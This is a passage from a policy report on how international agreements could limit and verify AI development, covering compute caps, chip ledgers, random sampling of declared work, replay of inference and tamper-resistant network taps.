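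An agreement could limit automated AI research in several ways. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then use no more than 15 percent of it for research into greater capabilities. The company in its example starts at 64 percent. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), compares this cap with a "lag", which lets researchers use only AI that is at least a set number of months old, and a "freeze", which bars models above a chosen capability level from AI research. To check a lag or a freeze, a Verifier would need records of which model handled each internal request.

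A developer could get around the 15 percent cap by relabelling its work, as it could with an exemption for safety research, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The cap also grows with the company. If its stock of chips doubles, 15 percent of the new stock is 30 percent of the original. Two states trying not to race would do better to cap the absolute amount instead of a percentage.

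Scher and colleagues go further and would ban research into better general-purpose training methods. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which inspectors would compare with the training code. Inspecting code can't detect ideas that researchers haven't yet used, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find those. They think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

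The last candidate is a limit on chip production. Scher and colleagues would allow enough new chips each year to replace old ones and expand modestly, so that no state could stockpile for a breakout. Monitors would watch a few factories and suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A production limit does not cover chips already sold. If it counts chips rather than H100-equivalents, manufacturers can comply and still increase total computing power by making each chip faster.

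### How the published limits compare

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits: those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The table gives their figures, with computing speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100s running at peak speed. The last row assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

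| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Post-training banned above | 10²³ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Training monitored or licensed above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
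| Clusters monitored or licensed above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
| Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the training ban | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | 8 years |

Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists the 10²⁵ FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict ban, but that earlier paper's discussion of thresholds mentions it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

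The strict caps differ by a factor of a thousand. The trillion-weight model in this report's first example took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 120 times what Scher and colleagues would permit and about an eighth of what Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would. A cap of 10²⁴ would ban training runs as large as some that companies have already done, while a cap of 10²⁷ would allow several more increases in size.

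Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. But governments cannot scrap a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Their agreement therefore lets people keep using those models but applies the post-training cap to any further training of them.

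The limits within a single proposal also interact. *A Narrow Path* caps cluster speed so low that the largest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach the legal maximum for a training run. In practice, the speed cap would be the main constraint, holding a one-year run on one cluster to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, so a developer could reach his training-run limit in under ten months.

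### From operations to chips

An inspector counts chips and days, so the parties need a way to convert a FLOP limit into both. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives

days to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, and 16 chips about five years. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 290 days, and 1,000 chips about 79 years.

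A lower limit gives a larger safety margin but requires the parties to monitor far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a site able to break the 10²⁷ limit within a year would draw around 100 megawatts and be very hard to hide. A thousand chips would draw about one megawatt, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings, and would be much harder to find.

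The conversion also depends on assumptions that the parties would have to write down. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years rather than five. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their agreement would count each 8-bit operation as a full operation. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it counts as half and do twice as much training under the same cap.

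### Why a compute limit drifts from its purpose

These caps are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from arriving too soon, but capabilities depend on more than compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model as good as one from 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen chips, which now need five years to train such a model, would need about 200 days. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to cut the training limit to a ninth of its original level and the 16-chip threshold to fewer than two chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

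The parties can revise the limit, but they would need to agree on when and by how much. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so a government that benefited from the old limit could block approval and let the change lapse.

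A developer can avoid the cap by using more computation at inference. Letting a finished model work through a problem at greater length often produces better answers. If the model writes 100 times as many tokens, each answer takes roughly 100 times as much computation, but the weights do not change and the training total stays the same. Scher and colleagues accept that the trend toward heavier inference could weaken their agreement.

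Developers could also get around a limit on training compute through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's ability for much less compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from. A rule that counts only the compute used to train the new model would not account for the ability it gained from the stronger one. The parties could add the older model's compute to the total, but they would then have to decide how much to add for a model trained on web pages that happen to contain a lot of AI-written text.

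AI that does AI research could cause the fastest drift, because it may find the algorithms that make the cap obsolete. It runs as inference, possibly on chips that the agreement allows for ordinary services. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. They were less worried about such research in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much. Amodei's September essay suggests that this has changed, so an agreement signed now could not safely leave out inference.

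### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

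The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of its length. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research did not stop. Its staff and their AI tools could keep improving the methods for the next run and so make up most of the lost time.

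If a treaty had required this delay, a Verifier with good access could have confirmed that no large pretraining run took place between November and January, and still have badly misjudged the pace of AI development. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to post-training them, as part of its normal cycle. There is no public evidence of that, but an observer who could see only that pretraining had stopped could not rule it out.

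A delay is also hard to write into a treaty because it has to be measured from when training would otherwise have started, and only the developer knows that date. States could declare their training schedules in advance, but each would then have a reason to declare an early start and get credit for postponing it. A ban on large runs before a fixed calendar date would avoid this.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that a developer applying this rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends requiring by law, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three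 and a half to five months.

The comparison is tilted towards the waiting period, because it would apply to every new AI model while the pretraining delay happened once. The figures also come from a single model whose estimates are very uncertain, and from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Still, the difference plausibly arises because a waiting period acts on the process that speeds up research, while the pretraining delay left it running.

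### Compute limits, or rules on models and uses?

Most advocates of compute limits agree that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might restrict development and deployment through international approval of each developer's safety case. They used pretraining compute instead because AI safety was not understood well enough for that. A compute limit can stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such a limit does not depend on testers having thought of every danger.

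A numerical limit also gives the parties less to argue about. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and both sides could try to measure the size of an explosion.

The case for rules on models and their uses is that they target harm more directly than a compute cap does. A compute cap can forbid a large, harmless medical model while permitting a small model that is good at designing pathogens. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body exempt the medical model, but the pathogen model would still be legal. A required test might catch it. Promises about military uses are harder to check, as a later section explains.

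Tests are also proxies. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a compute limit, or scored below a certain mark on a risk test, would not show that the rule addresses the danger. Someone has to establish that separately. But compute limits and model tests tend to fail in different cases, which is a good reason to combine them. The compute limit can determine which runs are banned and which a state must declare, and the tests can show when that limit has become too loose.

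A checkable version of "do not race" might read as follows, with invented numbers. Neither state will allow anyone in its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting every run that has changed the model's weights and counting each operation in full, whatever the number format. Each will declare, one month in advance, any run above 10²³ operations. Neither will allow the use of a new model in AI research until it has passed agreed tests and 90 days have gone by. Every six months the technical body will recalculate the compute limits from the test results, and the new figures will take effect unless both governments object.

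The last provision reverses the default in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so one government could no longer use its veto to keep an outdated limit in force. Governments would also have to accept tighter limits they had not approved, which Washington and Beijing may both refuse to do.

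## What must be shown before a state can be called compliant?

A state complies with a limit on AI only if all of its large-scale computing obeys the rules, including any that the other side has never heard of. A Verifier cannot measure that directly, so Baker and colleagues divide it into four smaller claims. The state first declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it used them for. The Verifier then needs evidence that:

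1. The declared work ran as described.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
3. The declared work accounts for the computing done in known data centres.
4. No large amount of computing is hidden elsewhere.

Each claim rules out a different way of cheating. A state that wants to train a model above a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could declare the run as a weather simulation, or declare it honestly and hope that nobody adds up the operations. It could also leave the run undeclared and fit it between declared jobs at a known data centre, or train the model at a secret site.

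If all four claims are true, the state must be complying. If no large-scale computing is hidden, all of it happens at known sites. If the declared work accounts for everything at those sites, the state has declared all of it. And if the declarations are accurate and the declared work follows the rules, all of the state's large-scale computing follows the rules. In practice the Verifier will have some doubt about each claim, and the doubts add up. If it is 95 percent sure of each claim, and the doubts are independent, it is only 81 percent sure that all four are true.

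The argument covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The four claims therefore suit a cap of 10²⁵ or higher, but a state could break the 10²⁴ cap proposed by Scher and colleagues with a run too small to count as large-scale. A state could also split a forbidden run evenly between a known data centre and a hidden one, so that each half falls below the threshold. One remedy is to set the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold.

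Some rules need fewer checks. If an agreement limits only how much compute a state owns, the Verifier can take the state's declaration of ownership and look for hidden chips, without checking how any of the chips are used. If a state has promised to give another country access to a particular model, it has to show only that the answers came from this model and not a cheaper substitute.

### The weakest check

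Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Verifier would catch a false description 95 percent of the time, a breach in an honest declaration 99 percent of the time, undeclared work at a known site 90 percent of the time, and a hidden data centre 40 percent of the time. A state that wants to cheat and knows these odds will build the hidden data centre, so the overall detection rate is about 40 percent. Raising the rate for known sites from 90 to 99 percent would not change that. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden data centres that works half the time would raise the overall rate to 70 percent, since the two methods together would miss only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of them. The overall rate is only approximately equal to the lowest individual rate, because a hidden data centre might cost so much that the state prefers a riskier method.

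This is a useful test of any new verification technology. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches them. That would help show that declarations are accurate and that nothing else ran on the same machines. It would not show that the declared work was allowed, or that the state had no other data centre.

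Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks, according to where the chips are: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing all new chips into monitored facilities, and finding the existing chips outside them. The first task covers everything Baker and colleagues ask about known data centres. The other two split the problem of hidden computing, which helps because new chips come from a few known factories, while old ones could be anywhere. If monitors track every new chip, a hidden stock cannot grow, and the Verifier needs to search for old chips only when the agreement begins.

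Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation. Monitors can still watch known chips one by one, but a smaller secret site looks more like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about the monitored chips largely because inspectors could switch off any chip whose use they cannot determine. But their analysis assumes that the monitoring works as designed, and does not cover how the United States and China would check that it does on each other's territory.

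### Correctness and completeness

The four claims grew out of nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), the agency has to verify the "correctness and completeness" of what most states declare. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that correctness means the state has not diverted the material it declared, and completeness means it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

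For AI, correctness corresponds to the claim that declared work ran as described, and completeness to the two claims about undeclared computing, one for known sites and one for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues added the claim about required properties because an AI developer can honestly declare something the agreement forbids.

Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material and had little ability to check whether states had declared all their material. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's governing bodies then reaffirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to check for undeclared material, and the agency began a multi-year effort to get better at detecting it. Many states have since accepted an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

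The IAEA still reports the two findings separately. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61 states with an additional protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 31 states without the protocol. The narrower conclusion means that the agency has checked the declared material but cannot yet vouch for the rest. It is not in itself an accusation. An AI Verifier could usefully report in the same way, instead of calling a state "compliant" when it has examined only the data centres on the state's list.

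Correctness can also become impossible to check. In a June statement on the agency's 2025 results, the EU (2026) noted that inspectors could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. It also said that Iran's lack of cooperation had left the agency unable to verify the country's declared highly enriched uranium. A declaration may have been true when the state made it, but the Verifier needs continued access to know whether it is still true.

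Completeness is generally harder to establish because it requires showing that something does not exist. A state can prove that it has a powerful model by letting others use it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes three ways in which verifiers cope with this. They start from declarations, which are finite and contain specific claims. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also account for a resource that any violation would need and that exists in a known quantity, such as chips, because tracing more of it to permitted uses leaves less for forbidden ones.

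### A ledger for 500,000 chips

Suppose a state declares 500,000 H100s and reports on their use every 100 days. In each period, it must account for 50 million chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day.

| Entry | Chip-days (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (500,000 chips × 100 days) | 50 | 100% |
| Declared training | 10 | 20% |
| Declared inference | 30 | 60% |
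| Declared non-AI work | 2 | 4% |
| Idle, under repair or switched off | 8 | 16% |
| Left over | 0 | 0% |
| Measurement error | ±1 | ±2% |

Although the ledger balances, the state could have used up to a million chip-days for something else if the Verifier's measurements could be wrong by 2 percent of capacity. That equals using 10,000 chips in secret for the whole period, or all 500,000 for 29 minutes a day.

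To compare chip time with a treaty limit, the Verifier has to convert it into operations, as in the previous section. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies do this for each customer and check the totals against the chip-hours they billed. At 40 percent of peak speed, a million chip-days come to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden computing that a 2% error allows in 100 days | Error small enough to rule out a forbidden run in 100 days |
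|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 35 times the limit | Under 0.06% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 times the limit | Under 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5% of the limit | Under 58% |

So the same ledger is strong evidence of compliance with the loosest published limit but nearly useless for the strictest. The error also grows with the state's stock of chips. For a state with five million chips, a 2 percent error would be 100,000 chips.

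Two percent may well be optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, ranges from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Even within a single large training run, Meta saw its chips' output vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Random errors mostly cancel out, so if 500,000 meters were each independently off by 2 percent, the error in the total would be about 0.003 percent. An error that affects every chip in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about utilization, is more dangerous because it doesn't cancel out.

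Suppose the Verifier credits the state with 10 million chip-days for its declared training because it thinks 40 percent is the best utilization anyone can achieve. If the state's engineers have secretly reached 45 percent, the training takes only 8.9 million chip-days and leaves 1.1 million free, slightly more than the whole measurement error. The Verifier could guard against this by assuming 45 percent, but then an honest state that manages only 40 would seem to have 1.1 million chip-days missing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a state run its chips more efficiently, but this would also give a rival useful technology.

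More detailed measurements might catch what the totals miss. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip to detect training hidden in short bursts among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, it relied on earlier recordings of the declared work. When the operator ran training during those recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. A false description can therefore also defeat the check for undeclared work, so the four claims are not entirely separate in practice.

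The parties could also shut down some chips, a measure Scher and colleagues keep as a fallback, so that inspectors have fewer to account for. If the fictional state switched off 200,000 of its chips and inspectors could confirm this almost perfectly, the 2 percent error would apply only to the other 300,000. The state could then hide the work of 6,000 chips instead of 10,000.

To account for chips that the state never declared, the Verifier needs a second ledger, which counts the chips themselves. Suppose that the state declares 500,000 chips, but factory and sales records show deliveries of 515,000, and inspectors confirm that 5,000 were destroyed. The other 10,000 are missing. They may be in a forgotten warehouse or in a secret data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find only sites of about that size or larger. The error in the first ledger could hide the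 work of another 10,000 chips, so the state could have 20,000 working in secret. As Harack and colleagues point out, a secret chip factory would make even this total too low, although the money and skilled people that a country puts into its known factories are not available for secret ones.

### Which evidence bears on which claim?

Baker and colleagues group the most promising methods into six "layers" (the first six rows of the table below). Each layer could in principle check all four claims on its own, so using several gives the Verifier a backup for each claim. The three technical layers still need a lot of research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them. The three that rely on people could be ready sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators. The layers can also protect each other. For example, a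 state needs engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might reveal it.

| Source of evidence | Declared work ran as described | Declared work has the required properties | Known data centres accounted for | No large computing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed record of each job | Tests run inside secure chips | Complete set of signed records | Chips that refuse unapproved work |
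| Network taps | Traffic that fits the declaration | Tests on separate, trusted chips | No unexplained traffic | Servers that refuse unapproved work |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Recomputation of samples, since sensors alone cannot show this | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Power use that fits the declared work | Records tracking chips from factory to disposal |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of false records | Reports of skipped or rigged tests | Reports of undeclared jobs | Reports of secret sites |
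| Staff interviews | Conflicting accounts of a job | Conflicting accounts of test results | Conflicting accounts of how staff used the chips | Unexplained staff transfers or purchases |
| National intelligence | Internal records that contradict the declaration | Private test results | Messages about undeclared jobs | Agents' reports and intercepted messages |
| Satellite images (a supplement to the six layers) | – | – | – | Large buildings with unusual cooling equipment |

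## How can declared computing be checked?

A Verifier can check declared computing without repeating all of it. The Prover first fixes its records so that it cannot change them later. The Verifier then picks some records at random, has the work they describe rerun, and compares the results with the declaration. The Prover cannot know in advance which records will be picked, so it risks detection if it cheats on a useful scale.

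### One request, from the chip to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question, and the operator has declared that the chips used to answer it run one approved model and do no training. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, follows such a request through a proposed checking system.

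The question and its answer travel to and from the chips over an optical fibre. A network tap copies everything on the fibre, including file transfers and other customers' requests, without sorting it. The tap divides the data into groups of packets and puts each group through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any amount of data into a short code, often 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. The tap sends only the codes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data and a manifest of which codes cover which jobs.

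These codes are cryptographic commitments. Without them, the Prover could wait to hear which records the Verifier wanted and then fabricate innocent-looking ones. A commitment only stops the Prover from changing a record afterwards, so the Prover can still commit to a false record.

Later, the Verifier challenges the code that covers the customer's question. The Prover supplies the matching data and anything else needed to repeat the work, such as the exact weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were handling together. This all goes into a sealed facility, described in a later section. Computers there confirm that the data produces the committed code, rerun the approved model on the question, and compare the answer with the one that left the data centre. Other software then checks that the job was allowed. If every check succeeds, the Verifier learns only that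 the challenged codes passed.

The Prover fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data gives a different code. A different answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from a false declaration or only a technical fault. Each side also runs the check on its own computers, and if the results differ, none leave the facility until the two sides have found out why. Cankaya does not yet say how they would investigate.

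The parties also have to settle how much data each code covers. Cankaya et al.'s *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which each code covers 150 one-token packets. If two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other, the first code covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the Prover has to reproduce both answers to meet a challenge on that code. One code per packet would require little computation per challenge but an enormous number of codes, while one code for a month of traffic would require the Prover to repeat a month of work.

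Very small groups also leak secrets. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a Verifier who received a code for a single token could hash every token and see which one matched. The paper calculates that a specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could, within a month, identify almost any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Ten tokens per code would be safer, and unpredictable details in the data, such as the exact time, would also defeat such guessing.

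### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the Prover has committed to a large number of records, or "segments", and a fraction *p* of them are false. If each check always exposes a false segment, *k* random checks will all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For this chance to reach 95 percent, *k* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). That comes to 299 checks if 1 percent of segments are false, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are false.

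| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed if each always exposes a false segment | Checks needed if each exposes a false segment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so 299 checks are enough whether the state has declared a million segments or a billion. Sampling could therefore work for very large data centres.

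The arithmetic depends on several assumptions. The Verifier must choose segments at random after the Prover has committed, and the Prover must be unable to predict or influence the choice. The pool must include every segment, since no sample can include work that the records leave out. The last column also assumes that misses are independent, so more checks will not help if the Prover has found a way to fool the check every time. The 95 percent is the chance of catching a state that cheats this much, not the chance that a state which passes is honest.

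The formula also counts segments, not operations. If some segments contain a thousand times as much computing as others, a state could hide a lot of training in a few large ones. The Verifier should either divide the work into segments with equal amounts of computing or sample large segments more often.

If declared work is divided into equal pieces, sampling works well even when limits are strict. The fictional state in the previous section had 500,000 chips, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP disguised as ordinary declared work would be about 0.6 percent of that, and around 520 checks would probably catch it. The same chance of catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 5,200 checks. With a 2 percent measurement error, the compute ledger could not rule out either run.

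False alarms limit how much a Verifier can gain by checking more segments. If a check wrongly fails one honest segment in 10,000, an honest state still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 checks. One failed check therefore cannot automatically count as a breach, but a rule that forgives occasional failures lets a cheating state pass off some violations as false alarms.

Sampling also makes it practical to use checks that require a lot of computing. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover could show mathematically that a model produced an answer without revealing the weights or the answer. In a published test, one proof for a model with 13 billion weights took one GPU 803 seconds. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could still produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's work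 was false. Frontier models are far larger, and Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until they require less computing.

### Repeating parts of a training run

A training run can take months, but developers save copies of the model's weights, called "checkpoints", at intervals, and a Verifier can start checking from any of them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments use checkpoints to check compliance with rules on large training runs, building on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how, under this proposal, software on the chips would save the weights from time to time, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server that the Verifier trusts. Inspectors would then examine the logs from a sample of chips.

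To check one segment of the run, the Verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the declared code on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the developer divided the trillion-weight run from this report's first section into 100,000 equal segments, each would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and repeating 299 of them would take about 3.6 × 10²³, or 0.3 percent of the original run. A thousand H100s could do that in about ten days. Storing the checkpoints would be a heavier burden. At two terabytes each, they would take up 200 petabytes, and probably several times more, because they must also include the running averages that training programs keep for every weight.

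Random sampling could easily miss a developer who secretly trained a better model elsewhere and swapped in its weights at a single point in the declared run. Only one segment in 100,000 would be false, and 299 random checks would find it about 0.3 percent of the time. The Verifier would also need to examine the segments in which the weights moved unusually far or the model suddenly improved.

Shavit called for further work on protocols that are both provably secure and efficient. In April 2026, Ansari rated proof of training as plausible but said it had no working prototype. Training traffic is also much harder to capture than a chatbot's, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya would check inference first and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

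### When an honest answer comes out slightly different

Repeating inference with the same model and the same question may not give the same answer, because chips round their numbers and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in progress.

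These differences matter when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. A tiny rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A Verifier who only generated the answer again and compared the two might therefore accuse an honest operator.

DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, is one way to deal with this. The Verifier feeds the model the answer the Prover declared and checks whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token at that point. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the chips can process all the tokens at once. According to Cankaya, DiFR can detect whether an operator has substituted a version of the model with more coarsely rounded weights, or made any other change that affects the numbers at least as much.

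But tolerating small differences also lets a cheating state hide data in the output. Whenever two tokens would both pass the check, the operator can choose between them, and a long series of such choices can encode a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the attacker controls every answer.

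The alternative is to make the replay exact. If the Prover records everything that affects the order of the arithmetic, the Verifier can repeat the additions in the same order and get the same bits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes its models' inference fully repeatable. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of a small model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the original chip's arithmetic in software, though the simulator is not yet efficient.

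One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay would force operators to freeze their whole software stack, and that the slowdown would push even honest operators to move work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, which seems about right on the evidence so far.

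### A tap that neither side has to trust

With a tap on the Prover's data centre, the Verifier worries that the Prover will hide messages in the traffic, and the Prover worries that the tap will send out more than hashes. Either side could build a tap it trusts, but the other would suspect the tap's chips. The fingerprinting paper proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would work even if neither side trusts the other's chips.

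The device would sit on the links between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The Verifier relies on a processor in the device to hash the traffic. A passive splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes out gives the Prover an identical copy of the light. In its simplest form, the splitter is two strands of glass fused together. The Prover can calculate the same hashes from its own data and compare them with the copy to confirm that nothing else left. Equipment controlled by the Prover also resends the hashes on a regular schedule, so that the Verifier's processor cannot signal by varying their timing. Another splitter lets the Verifier check that this equipment has not altered the hashes.

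Ordinary network traffic also has places to hide a message. For example, a client can send one bit per connection by choosing between port numbers 5000 and 5001. At a thousand requests a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device would overwrite such fields with random values, but whoever picked those values could use them to send messages too. To prevent this, each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. The result is random as long as one side chose at random.

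Nobody has built the device, so its cost has not been measured. The paper estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. Storage might be the Prover's largest expense. By a deliberately pessimistic estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, and drives to hold that would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

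The only measured speed comes from a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that rate, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. But they assumed a single owner would trust the equipment, and no one has tested the full combination in hardware.

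A more basic limit is that the design does not stop the chips from doing secret work. It only makes it hard to send the results out through the monitored links. An employee could carry the results out on a drive, or the chips might transmit them by radio or through the power lines. The device therefore needs guards, inspections and shielding around it. The paper leaves the problem of hidden messages sent into the data centre for later work.

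### Power, memory and the chips' own records

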